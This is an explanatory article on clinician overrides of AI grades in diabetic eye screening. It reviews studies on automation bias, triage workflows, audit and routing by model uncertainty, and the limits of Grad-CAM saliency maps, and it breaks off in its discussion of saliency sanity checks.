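# Clinician override of AI screening results: reason codes, audit records and routing by model uncertainty

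## AI-assisted screening and the point at which a clinician can overrule it

In medical screening, an override is a clinician's recorded decision to reject or replace the grade an artificial intelligence (AI) model gave an image. AI software now reads mammograms, chest scans and retinal photographs alongside people, and the two sometimes disagree. The clinic's workflow determines whether anyone can act on a disagreement, and in some workflows no clinician opens the image.

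Diabetic eye screening is a good worked example because it uses few grades and guidelines attach an action to each. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Timely laser treatment or injections into the eye can prevent loss of sight, but the disease often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. According to the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017), about one in three people with diabetes has some retinopathy, and about one in ten has a form that threatens vision.

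Screening means examining people who feel well in order to find the minority who need a specialist. According to the same guidelines, having ophthalmologists screen everybody is an inefficient use of their time, even in countries with enough of them. Programmes therefore have trained staff photograph the retina and trained graders sort the photographs. England screens about 2.2 million people a year this way, with up to three human graders per set of images, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician.

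### From a grade to a referral

A grade is a category of severity that helps determine whether to refer a patient to an ophthalmologist. Most of the world bases this decision on a five-level scale that specialists agreed on at a workshop in 2002. Clinical trials already had a finer scale, but according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), it had too many levels and rules for everyday practice, and the vast majority of physicians who managed diabetic patients did not use it. The table gives the five levels and the actions that the International Council of Ophthalmology recommends where resources are good.

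| Grade | What the examiner finds | Next examination | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | No abnormalities | 1–2 years | No |
| Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only (tiny bulges in the capillaries) | 6–12 months | No |
| Moderate non-proliferative | Microaneurysms plus other signs, such as small haemorrhages or fatty deposits, but less than severe | 3–6 months | Yes |
| Severe non-proliferative | Any of: 20 or more haemorrhages in each quadrant; beaded veins in two quadrants; abnormal small vessels within the retina in one quadrant | Under 3 months | Yes |
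| Proliferative | Growth of new vessels, or bleeding into the vitreous gel or just in front of the retina | Under 1 month | Yes |

Diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, can appear at any level of the scale, so graders assess it separately. When the swelling reaches the very centre, the guidelines call for referral and re-examination at one month.

Some grade corrections matter much more than others. Under the international table, changing an eye's grade from mild to moderate turns a recall into a referral, while changing it from moderate to severe only brings the appointment forward. The referral threshold is also a policy choice. Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System*, built their software around Mexican guidelines, under which referral to a retina specialist starts at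 severe disease and a moderate case returns to primary care after six months. A clinician who changes "moderate" to "mild" would cancel a referral under the international table, but would lengthen a recall from six months to twelve under the Mexican guidelines.

Some images never get a grade. Moya-Sánchez and colleagues assessed image quality for 1,046 patients, and only 797 had fully gradable photographs. In their system, a trained member of staff decides on the spot whether to retake the picture. Asking for a retake is not an override, because there is no AI grade yet to reject. If nobody can obtain an adequate view of the retina, the International Council of Ophthalmology advises referral.

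### How probabilities become a grade

A grading model computes a probability for each possible answer, and a fixed rule turns the probabilities into a grade. *MultiRetNet* (Islam, Deo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that was tested on 85 eyes, 12 with macular oedema and 73 without. The model gave a probability of oedema for each eye, and any eye whose probability was above a chosen decision threshold counted as positive.

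At the usual threshold of 0.50, the model detected 10 of the 12 affected eyes and raised no false alarms among the 73 healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it detected, was 83.3%, and its specificity, the share of healthy eyes it correctly classified as healthy, was 100%. When Islam and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30, the model detected all 12 affected eyes but raised one false alarm, so sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity fell to 98.6% (72/73). At 0.10 it raised six false alarms, and at 0.90 it detected only four of the 12 affected eyes.

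The model stayed the same and only the cut-off changed. Even if a missed case and an unnecessary referral were equally harmful, a cut-off of 0.30 would be better than 0.50 on these eyes because it produced one error instead of two. But Islam and colleagues compared the cut-offs on the same 85 eyes they used to measure performance, so results on new patients will probably be somewhat worse.

The model grades retinopathy severity without a threshold. It gives a probability for each of three classes: no disease, non-proliferative disease and proliferative disease. The AI grade is the class with the highest probability. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the highest can be below 0.5.

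### Where the AI sits, and who can still say no

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) catalogues 104 AI products for reading medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. It sorts them by their place in the clinical workflow, and 59% are triage devices, which run before a clinician reads the scan. A radiology triage device flags suspicious scans so that a clinician opens them sooner. The clinician still makes the diagnosis for every scan, flagged or not, and can disagree with the device on any of them, so the effect of a missed flag is that she reads the scan later.

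In diabetic eye screening, "triage" usually means that the software mostly decides which images a human sees. In the English studies that Retinal Physician describes, the software reads every set of images first. All the positive cases go to human graders, along with a random 10% of the negative ones as a quality check. The other 90% of negatives go straight to recall without human review. Graders can therefore override any positive result but only the negative ones in the sample, so they have little chance of catching disease the software missed.

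How much clinicians then have to override depends heavily on the product. Retinal Physician cites a 2025 evaluation of eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening encounters in north-east London. Among encounters with no visible retinopathy, the false-positive rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across the systems. If used across England, the best system would remove about 77% of encounters from the human queue and the worst about 26%.

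AI can also assist while the clinician is still reading the image. Detection aids mark suspicious spots, and diagnostic aids add a score or category. An override is most direct at this stage because the person deciding has both the image and the AI grade in front of her. The AI grade can also most easily influence her judgement at this stage, before she has formed her own.

When the AI is the second reader, the clinician commits to a grade first. If the AI's grade differs, she can keep her own, which is also an override. A programme may instead take that decision from her and send the case to another reader for arbitration.

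An autonomous system replaces the human read, so no clinician can override its result on the day of screening. The first to receive FDA authorisation was for diabetic retinopathy, after a 2018 trial of 900 primary care patients. Retinal Physician reports that it had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity for disease worse than mild. An ophthalmologist who later examines a referred patient may correct a false positive, but there is no similar check on a false negative before the next screening visit. At that sensitivity, the system would miss about 13 of every 100 people with more-than-mild disease.

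### MultiRetNet

Islam and colleagues designed MultiRetNet for use while retinal images are being read, and its output is a flag for a clinician to review. The model takes a colour photograph of the retina and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan of the same eye from the same visit. The OCT scan shows the retinal layers in cross-section and makes trapped fluid visible. A separate neural network turns each image into 1,280 numbers. The model joins the two lists, compresses them to 512 numbers, and uses those to compute the retinopathy grade and the probability of macular oedema. It also produces a saliency map for each image, a heatmap that estimates which regions influenced the output.

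The data came from one hospital in Dhaka, the Bangladesh Eye Hospital and Institute. Of the 425 eyes listed, one lacked an image file, which left 424 eyes from 222 patients. Four ophthalmologists had graded them on the international scale, but the dataset merged mild, moderate and severe non-proliferative disease into one class. This hides the most important distinction in the table above, because a clinician who sees only microaneurysms can agree with the AI grade "non-proliferative" and still have no reason to refer under the international guidelines. Islam and colleagues avoid this problem by referring every non-proliferative eye at standard urgency, every eye with oedema for examination of the macula, and proliferative eyes for urgent treatment planning. Eyes with neither retinopathy nor oedema return to annual screening.

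The model graded 70 of the 85 test eyes correctly (82.4%): 50 of 59 healthy eyes, 11 of 16 with non-proliferative disease and 9 of 10 with proliferative disease. It classified the tenth proliferative eye as healthy. Labelling every eye healthy would have scored 69%. A version that used the OCT scan alone also reached 82.4%, but identified only 5 of the 10 proliferative eyes. Islam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the combined model and either single-image version, which is unsurprising with so few eyes.

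The 82.4% figure may be too high. Islam and colleagues split the data by eye rather than by patient, and 202 of the 222 patients contributed both eyes, so one of a patient's eyes could be in the training set and the other in the test set. Both eyes share the same blood sugar history and were photographed at the same visit, which may have given the model an advantage on some of the test eyes. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the results, but nobody has measured by how much. They also have no data from a second hospital.

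The higher figure of 87.1%, which the paper presents as support from five-fold cross-validation, doesn't show how well the models perform on new eyes. Five-fold cross-validation normally trains a model five times and tests it each time on the fifth of the data held out from training. The 87.1% instead comes from pooling five models' answers on the same 85 test eyes, and according to the paper, each eye had been used to train four of the five models. Average accuracy on the held-out fifths was 80.0%.

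### Three imagined patterns

MultiRetNet is useful for studying overrides because its discussion section addresses what should happen when the clinician and the model disagree. Islam and colleagues "imagine three operational interaction patterns", but they did not build a review screen or observe any clinician using the model.

In the first pattern, the clinician accepts the AI grade because the grade and the heatmaps fit her own reading of the two images. The system stores an audit record, and the patient moves to the branch of the referral pathway for that grade.

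The second pattern begins with a heatmap that makes no clinical sense. Islam and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights a poorly registered region of the OCT scan, meaning a part that the machine has not lined up properly. The clinician rejects the AI grade and enters her own, with a reason code such as low image quality. The pattern does not obviously cover a clinician who finds the heatmap sensible, for example because it is centred on a real haemorrhage, but still thinks the grade is wrong.

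In the third pattern, the system acts on low model confidence before any clinician has looked at the case. When the model spreads its probability over several grades, a measure called predictive entropy rises, and the system automatically sends the case to a more senior reader or for a second opinion before anyone issues a referral. Islam and colleagues add that the "override threshold" should be lower for such cases, but they do not define that threshold or say how a clinic would set it.

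The paper describes all three patterns as straightforward to add, since the model already produces the probabilities and heatmaps and only the interface parts are missing: an override form, an audit log with an identifier for each prediction, and a routing rule. That may be true of the programming, but a clinical study would have to test whether clinicians reject the grades that are wrong and whether the routing picks out the eyes that need review. The paper leaves that study to future work and proposes that it measure missed cases, time to treatment and override rates.

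### Three example eyes

Three invented eyes put numbers on the patterns. None of them comes from the Dhaka data.

| | No retinopathy | Non-proliferative | Proliferative | AI grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | No retinopathy |
| Eye B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | Non-proliferative |
| Eye C | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | No retinopathy |

The clinician looks at Eye A, sees a healthy retina and accepts the grade. The patient comes back in a year.

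The AI grade for Eye B would mean a referral. However, the heatmap highlights a badly registered part of the OCT scan, and the clinician sees no disease in either image. She overrides the grade to "no retinopathy", so this patient, like the patient with Eye A, comes back in a year. She has either spared the patient an unnecessary appointment or missed disease that the model had found, and she has no way to tell which in the clinic that day. The model's confidence doesn't help her, because Eye B has the same three probabilities as Eye A in a different order, and the grade she rejects has the same probability as the one she accepted for Eye A.

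Eye C gets the same AI grade as Eye A, but with a much less decisive probability. "No retinopathy" is the most probable class at 0.48, yet the two disease classes together total 0.52. Under the third pattern, the case would go to a senior reader before anyone had agreed or disagreed with the AI grade. Islam and colleagues also scored their model on whether an eye had any retinopathy, counting it as diseased if the disease classes together exceeded one half. By that rule, Eye C is positive. Their test set appears to have contained four such eyes, because the model correctly classified 50 of the 59 healthy eyes under the highest-probability rule and only 46 under the two-way rule, while the number of diseased eyes it detected stayed at 23 of 26. All four were healthy, but four eyes are far too few to suggest that such cases usually are.

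## How clinicians come to accept or reject an AI grade

To override an AI grade, a clinician has to form her own reading of the image, see the AI grade, notice that the two differ, decide which to believe and record her decision. The clinician who read Eye B took all these steps when she rejected the AI grade. Without her own reading, she would have had nothing to compare the AI grade with and would probably have referred the patient.

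Automation bias and anchoring can both distort a clinician's decision to accept or reject an AI grade. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against evidence one would otherwise have weighed. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the clinician sees the AI grade first, both biases make her more likely to accept it. If she has already recorded her own grade, anchoring makes her more likely to keep it, which protects her from a wrong AI grade but also makes a right one less likely to correct her mistakes.

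| Step | AI grade comes first | AI grade sits beside the image | AI grade appears after she locks her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a reading | She already knows the proposed answer | She may look at either one first | She has only the image |
| Noticing a difference | She has to doubt the proposal and go looking | Depends on whether she formed a view before reading the grade | The software compares two recorded grades |
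| Weighing it | The AI grade is the starting point | Either may be the starting point | Her own grade is the starting point |
| Acting | She accepts or replaces the AI grade | She accepts or replaces the AI grade | She keeps or revises her own grade, and both stay on record |

### Following a wrong grade

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in image reading. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

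| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These huge differences don't carry over directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated and that 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. It is hard to say which way the high error rate pushed the result. Readers who often see errors may become suspicious, so they could be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion from a product that rarely fails.

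The experiment also lacks a baseline. Every reading came with a suggestion, so radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms even without one. A 2026 trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included such a baseline. Physicians made the same mistake as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they saw its wrong diagnosis, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when the wrong diagnosis was hidden from them. Without the hidden condition, one might have blamed the AI for all 29 errors. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

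A mammography study from July 2026 used a commercial AI product and included a baseline of unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted the cases unaided, then again six weeks later with AI marks on the images, while cameras tracked their eyes. The final test set had 60 cases. The readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by the same team (Taib, Partridge and colleagues).

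The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) unaided, but 39% (between five and six) with the AI. This strongly supports the 2023 result, because the same readers had found many of these cancers on their own.

The eye-tracking data show that readers looked slightly less carefully at the missed cancers. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are tiny compared with the fall in detection. Readers may have looked at several of the cancers and decided that an unmarked spot couldn't be serious, which would be an error of judgment rather than search, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

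By contrast, readers did better with the AI when it raised false alarms. In 14 normal cases where the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI but only 21% without it. If automation bias simply meant following the AI's suggestions, they should have cleared fewer with it. But the marks carried scores out of 100, many of which may have been low, and a low score may have reassured readers. In one normal case with scores of 35 and 10, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without the AI, and only two did so with it.

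Dratsch's proposed safeguards include showing scores, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Scores can't help much when the system misses a cancer, because the reader sees no mark and therefore no score. They can help more with retinal grading, where the model computes a probability even for "no retinopathy". A clinician who saw the 0.48 next to Eye C's grade would have a reason to look again.

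In the July 2026 study, the AI suggestion was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher share than in clinical practice. The 32-point drop applies to cancers that the AI misses and is a poor guide to screening as a whole. In a study described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Their sensitivity was comparable (81.7% and 87.2%), and they took about 30 seconds per case either way. The study's abstract, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also reports that they were better overall at telling cancers from normal examinations when they used AI. AI can therefore improve readers' average results while making them worse on the cases it gets wrong.

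A clinician can also follow a wrong AI output without changing her grade. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainees in breast imaging chose the BI-RADS category and the management plan separately. When they had the category right and the AI estimate was wrong, they changed the plan to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. In eye screening, the equivalent would be a grader who records "mild" but refers the patient anyway because the software recommended it. An override form that records only changes to the grade would not show this.

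### Rejecting a right grade

Clinicians also reject suggestions that would have helped them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. They changed a wrong first decision to a right one after a correct suggestion in only 8.3% of cases.

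Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a correct AI suggestion, even though the suggestion agreed with their first answer. Non-experts were more likely than experts to use a correct suggestion to fix a mistake.

Accepting a wrong AI grade and overriding a correct one call for opposite remedies. Warning clinicians that the AI makes mistakes should reduce the first error but may increase the second. Which one a clinic should worry about depends on how accurate its clinicians and software are, and on which mistakes harm patients most.

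### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to help most against false alarms. When the AI in the 2023 mammography experiment suggested a category that was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other two groups did. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers, this evidence is only suggestive.

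There is much less evidence that experience protects readers when the AI misses something. The NHS readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still overlooked many cancers they had previously found. This is perhaps because an expert can examine a mark and recognise a harmless structure, but has no mark to examine when the AI misses a cancer.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected them. This is compatible with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, because the overall effect of assistance includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

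Experienced clinicians sometimes need the help, too. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI. A clinic that showed AI grades only to its junior staff would lose this benefit. The July 2026 results also don't support relying on senior staff to catch every AI error.

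### Easy agreement in Navarre

Most of these experiments are small and were done outside eye screening. The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has records from tens of thousands of retinal screenings. Specially trained general practitioners (GPs) there read the photographs and refer patients to an ophthalmologist if they see more than mild retinopathy or can't grade the image. The ophthalmologist then reviews the photographs and decides whether the patient needs an in-person eye examination.

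In July 2020 the hospital added NaIA-RD, software that proposes whether to refer each patient. GPs see the proposal before they assess the images. If they accept it, the hospital's computer system generates the clinical report automatically, so agreeing saves work. The software draws circles around possible lesions, but only when it recommends referral for retinopathy.

Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2024), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence*, compared 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened after it. The GPs came to agree more closely with the software, with Cohen's kappa rising from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also seemed to get better at choosing which patients to refer. Between 2018–2019 and 2022–2023, the referral rate fell by 13.3%, yet the share of screened patients whom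 ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%.

The study had no control group, so NaIA-RD may not be the only cause of the improvement. Photographs also got better over the same period. The software classed 12.2% of image sets as ungradable in 2019 and 7% in 2023. Better photographs alone would have reduced the number of unnecessary referrals.

The averages conceal large differences between the four GPs. The table covers the period after the hospital introduced NaIA-RD.

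| GP | Patients' image sets read | Referral proposals followed | Non-referral proposals followed | Patients referred | Patients called in for examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

GP 1 rejected more than three out of four referral proposals and read nearly half of the patients. The GPs read random image sets from the same population, so GP 1's patients were presumably about as sick as GP 3's. At GP 3's rate, ophthalmologists would have called in about 1,400 of GP 1's patients instead of about 400. Some of those extra 1,000 examinations might have found nothing, but others would very likely have found disease.

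An ophthalmologist reviewed 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 in which the software had proposed referral but the GP had graded the eye as mild and rejected the proposal. Without knowing the earlier decisions, the ophthalmologist judged 306 of them (93%) referable, so by this standard nearly all of these overrides were wrong. Pinto and colleagues deliberately picked the borderline cases, so the 93% does not apply to every referral proposal that a GP rejected.

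The automatic report did not lead GPs to agree with everything. They followed 98.1% of non-referral proposals but only 49.3% of referral proposals. Accepting either kind saved them work, so convenience alone does not explain the difference. Pinto and colleagues suspect that a lack of standard protocols and different levels of trust in AI were responsible. They also found that when an unusual number of poor photographs arrived in 2020 and 2021, GPs tried to read images they would previously have called ungradable, which avoided overloading the ophthalmologists.

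The non-referrals are more worrying because nobody checks the ones that GPs accept. GPs overrode only 180, and ophthalmologists found no retinopathy in 150 of these and moderate disease in two. Pinto and colleagues conclude that GPs did not find a single case of sight-threatening disease that NaIA-RD had missed, and that the software could safely do the first reading alone. But if the software missed a case and the GP accepted the proposal, the patient went back to annual screening and the data did not show the error.

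The GPs were also a weak check on the software. In a comparison on 122 patients from before NaIA-RD was in use, GPs had detected only 43.2% of those whom a majority of three ophthalmologists considered referable, while NaIA-RD detected 93.6%. The high agreement on non-referrals could reflect excellent software or GPs who accept whatever result they see. An ophthalmologist could find out which by reading a random sample of accepted non-referrals.

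The computer system could easily write the report from the GP's own decision, whether or not it matched the proposal. She would still save time on paperwork, but agreeing would no longer be quicker than disagreeing. Comparing this version with the existing one would also show how much the automatic report affects decisions, which the Navarre data can't do.

### Drafts that stay unless someone deletes them

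Pre-filled text creates a similar imbalance, because deleting a sentence takes more effort than leaving it in place. *Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested pre-filled text with trainee eye doctors looking for wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina. The software drafts a list of findings for each OCT scan and offers a heatmap that the reader can switch on or off.

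Eight residents read 15 eyes without help, then 15 with the draft and the heatmap, then 15 without help again. With help, they made 4.76 correct diagnoses per minute, compared with 3.40 without it, and spent 2.4 seconds per eye editing their comments, compared with 7.2. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 93.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant. All the residents read the three sets in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed.

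The residents kept 85.5% of the 497 findings that the software drafted, deleted the rest and added 19 of their own. Li and colleagues take the deletions and additions as a sign of active editing. But a high retention rate is good only if the retained findings are correct. In an earlier test with four residents, the software sometimes inserted "hemorrhage", a term outside its approved vocabulary that Li and colleagues considered high-risk. The residents deleted it 71% of the time and left it in the notes the other 29%.

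Li and colleagues recommend that the clinician read the scan without AI first, confirm each drafted finding she wants to keep, and be able to dismiss the AI's help quickly. The first and last recommendations match what the residents did on their own. One resident's "first instinct was to click off the overlay" to see the raw image. In an earlier test with the heatmap alone, residents usually formed an impression before switching it on, and having it did not make them faster.

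Confirming each finding would probably catch more errors, but it could cancel out the time saved. The draft cut editing by 4.8 seconds per eye, and residents recorded about five findings in each diseased eye, so confirmations of one second each would use up the saving on those eyes. It might be better to ask for confirmation only when a finding would change the diagnosis or the referral.

Some of the extra work is unrelated to the AI's output. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a retinal screening pilot in seven primary care practices serving Pacific communities. Local grading was paper-based, and staff had to enter each patient's next recall by hand. New Zealand also has its own grading scale, which most AI products don't match. If the AI and the grader use different scales, someone has to convert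 the grades before anyone can tell whether they disagree, and an apparent override may only reflect the difference in scales.

Staff had their own reasons for reluctance, including heavy workloads, fear of losing their jobs and worries about liability. Lay health workers had to learn to take photographs good enough for the software, and patients sometimes had to come back when the pictures failed. Dobson and colleagues report no outcome data, so their account can't show whether any of this changed graders' decisions. It suggests that a clinic should time the whole task, from opening the image to booking the recall, before concluding that clinicians agree with the AI because they trust it.

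### Locking the first reading

A clinic can guard against automation bias by hiding the AI grade until the clinician has recorded her own. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma and found that the experienced ones typically already worked in this order, making up their own minds before using AI as a "checker" or "validator".

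The July 2026 mammography results are a good reason to lock a reader's first grade before she sees the AI's. Readers who worked alone found about ten of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, and locking would have recorded those findings before the AI could influence anyone. A reader could still change her mind afterwards and wrongly accept the AI's grade, but the clinic would have both grades, and another reader could examine the disagreement. Li and colleagues did not test whether an unaided first reading works better than immediate AI help, and they propose a larger study to compare the two.

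If a clinician has to read every image anyway, locking her grade before she sees the AI's need not add much time. The software could show her the AI grade only when it differs from hers, so she would do extra work only on those cases.

Requiring a clinician to lock in an independent reading adds far more work when the AI is meant to spare people from reading images. Pinto and colleagues calculated that NaIA-RD, working without GPs, would have reduced the number of times someone had to review a patient's images by a factor of 4.27. If a GP had to lock in a reading for every patient, all 22,962 first readings would remain. English-style triage is also incompatible with an independent human reading of every patient's images.

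If a clinic locks readings only for the cases left after triage, graders can often guess the AI grade even when it is hidden, because most patients in the queue have been flagged. Suppose the software calls 250 of 1,000 patients positive, and graders receive those plus a random 10% of the 750 negatives. They would then read 325 patients, of whom 77% are AI-positive. A GP in Navarre could also guess the grade if she sorts her worklist by the software's referral score, which NaIA-RD allows.

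Some clinicians may decide on a grade and never revise it. Partridge and colleagues question whether experienced clinicians want to collaborate with AI, since many use it mainly for reassurance. If a clinician ignores every disagreement with the AI, its grade does not benefit the patient.

How much harm this does depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. Of the 122 Navarre patients in the comparison with ophthalmologists, 30 needed referral. The GPs had referred about 13 of them. NaIA-RD would have referred about 28, but would also have made roughly three more unnecessary referrals. GPs who never revised their locked readings would have left about 17 patients without a needed referral, compared with about two if they had accepted every proposal. In a clinic like that, locking the first reading makes sense only if someone other than the GP settles the disagreements.

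## Saliency maps as grounds for rejecting a grade

Islam and colleagues imagine a clinician who rejects an AI grade because its saliency map makes no clinical sense. They intend the maps to let her "verify or challenge the model's evidence" before she acts. Whether a strange map is a good reason to reject a grade depends on how the software makes the map and how often strange maps accompany correct grades.

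### How Grad-CAM makes a map

MultiRetNet's maps come from Grad-CAM, a common method that works from values inside the network rather than from the image. A convolutional network converts an image into a stack of small grids, called channels. Each channel responds to a visual pattern, and each of its cells holds a number, called an activation, for how strongly the pattern appears in that part of the image. In EfficientNet-B0, which MultiRetNet applies to both the photograph and the OCT scan, the last convolutional layer has 1,280 channels of 7 × 7 cells.

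Grad-CAM starts with the model's score for one class, usually the AI grade, before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The software computes the gradient of this score for every cell, which is the rate at which the score would change if the cell's activation rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all the cells in a channel to get the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

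$y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells (49 here). A positive weight means that stronger activation of the channel raises the score.

Next, the software multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij}^c=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

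Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image, smooths the steps between cells and lays the result over the image in colour.

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.4. A cell with activations of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and looks bright. A cell with activations of 1 and 3 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.7, which becomes zero. The second cell lowered the score, but on the map it looks the same as a cell that had no effect.

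The map therefore shows only what supported the grade. This makes it hard to use when the grade is "no retinopathy", because a healthy eye has no lesion to highlight and the clinician can't easily tell a sensible map from a strange one. Grad-CAM can make a map for any class, though. For Eye C, where "non-proliferative" was almost as probable as "no retinopathy", the map for "non-proliferative" would be more useful because it would show the clinician where to look for disease.

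Grad-CAM is also too coarse to outline a microaneurysm. The Dhaka photographs have a 45° field of view, which spans roughly 13 mm of retina, so each of the seven cells across the grid covers almost 2 mm. A microaneurysm is usually no more than about 0.1 mm wide. In the network's 224 × 224 input image, it would be about two pixels across, inside a cell 32 pixels across. Enlarging the grid smooths the cells into blobs that look more precise but add no information.

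The colours can also mislead because software commonly rescales each map so that its highest values get the brightest colour. If MultiRetNet rescales its two maps separately, a bright patch on the OCT map marks the most influential part of that scan, even if the scan as a whole barely affected the grade. The clinician then can't tell from Eye B's OCT map how much the photograph contributed.

Other methods give finer maps. Layer-CAM, which *VR-FuseNet* (2025) applies to retinal photographs, gives each location its own weight and also uses earlier layers of the network, where the grids are larger. Integrated gradients works on individual pixels. The software starts from a reference image, often a black one, and changes it in small steps into the real photograph. At each step it computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies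 the average by the difference between the pixel's real and reference values.

The pixel values add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the reference image, so they depend on the choice of reference. With a black reference, a black pixel gets a value of zero however much it influenced the grade, which is a drawback for a disease whose signs include dark haemorrhages.

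### Four combinations of grade and map

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, explains that a saliency map can be plausible without being faithful. A map is plausible if it highlights what a clinician would expect, such as a haemorrhage, and faithful if it reflects the calculation the model performed. A clinician can judge whether a map is plausible by looking at it, but not whether it is faithful.

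| | Plausible map | Implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| Right grade | Confirm the sign in the image and accept the grade | Accept the grade if the image supports it, and report the map, because the model may depend on something that will fail for other patients |
| Wrong grade | Override because of what the image shows, however convincing the map is | Override because of what the image shows, and record the strange map as well |

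The decision about the grade is the same across each row, so it shouldn't depend on the map. But the clinician doesn't know which row her case is in. She has her own reading of the image, and the map can help her only if implausible maps are much more common with wrong grades than with right ones.

Eye B could belong in either row of the right-hand column, because the map would highlight the same badly registered part of the OCT scan whether the eye was healthy or had a microaneurysm that the clinician overlooked. Her override is correct only if the eye is healthy.

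Suppose instead that the map had highlighted a small red dot in the photograph. The dot might be a microaneurysm, in which case the grade would be right, or a speck of dirt on the camera lens, in which case the grade would be wrong. The map would look plausible either way, so she could find out only by examining the dot.

### Why a strange map doesn't make the grade wrong

A clinician who rejects a grade because the saliency map highlights an area that seems irrelevant is making three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the map shows what the model used, that what the model used has nothing to do with the disease, and that a grade reached on a bad basis is wrong.

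*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. One test replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, which erases what it has learned. The other compared maps from a normally trained model with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the model learned should change a great deal in both tests.

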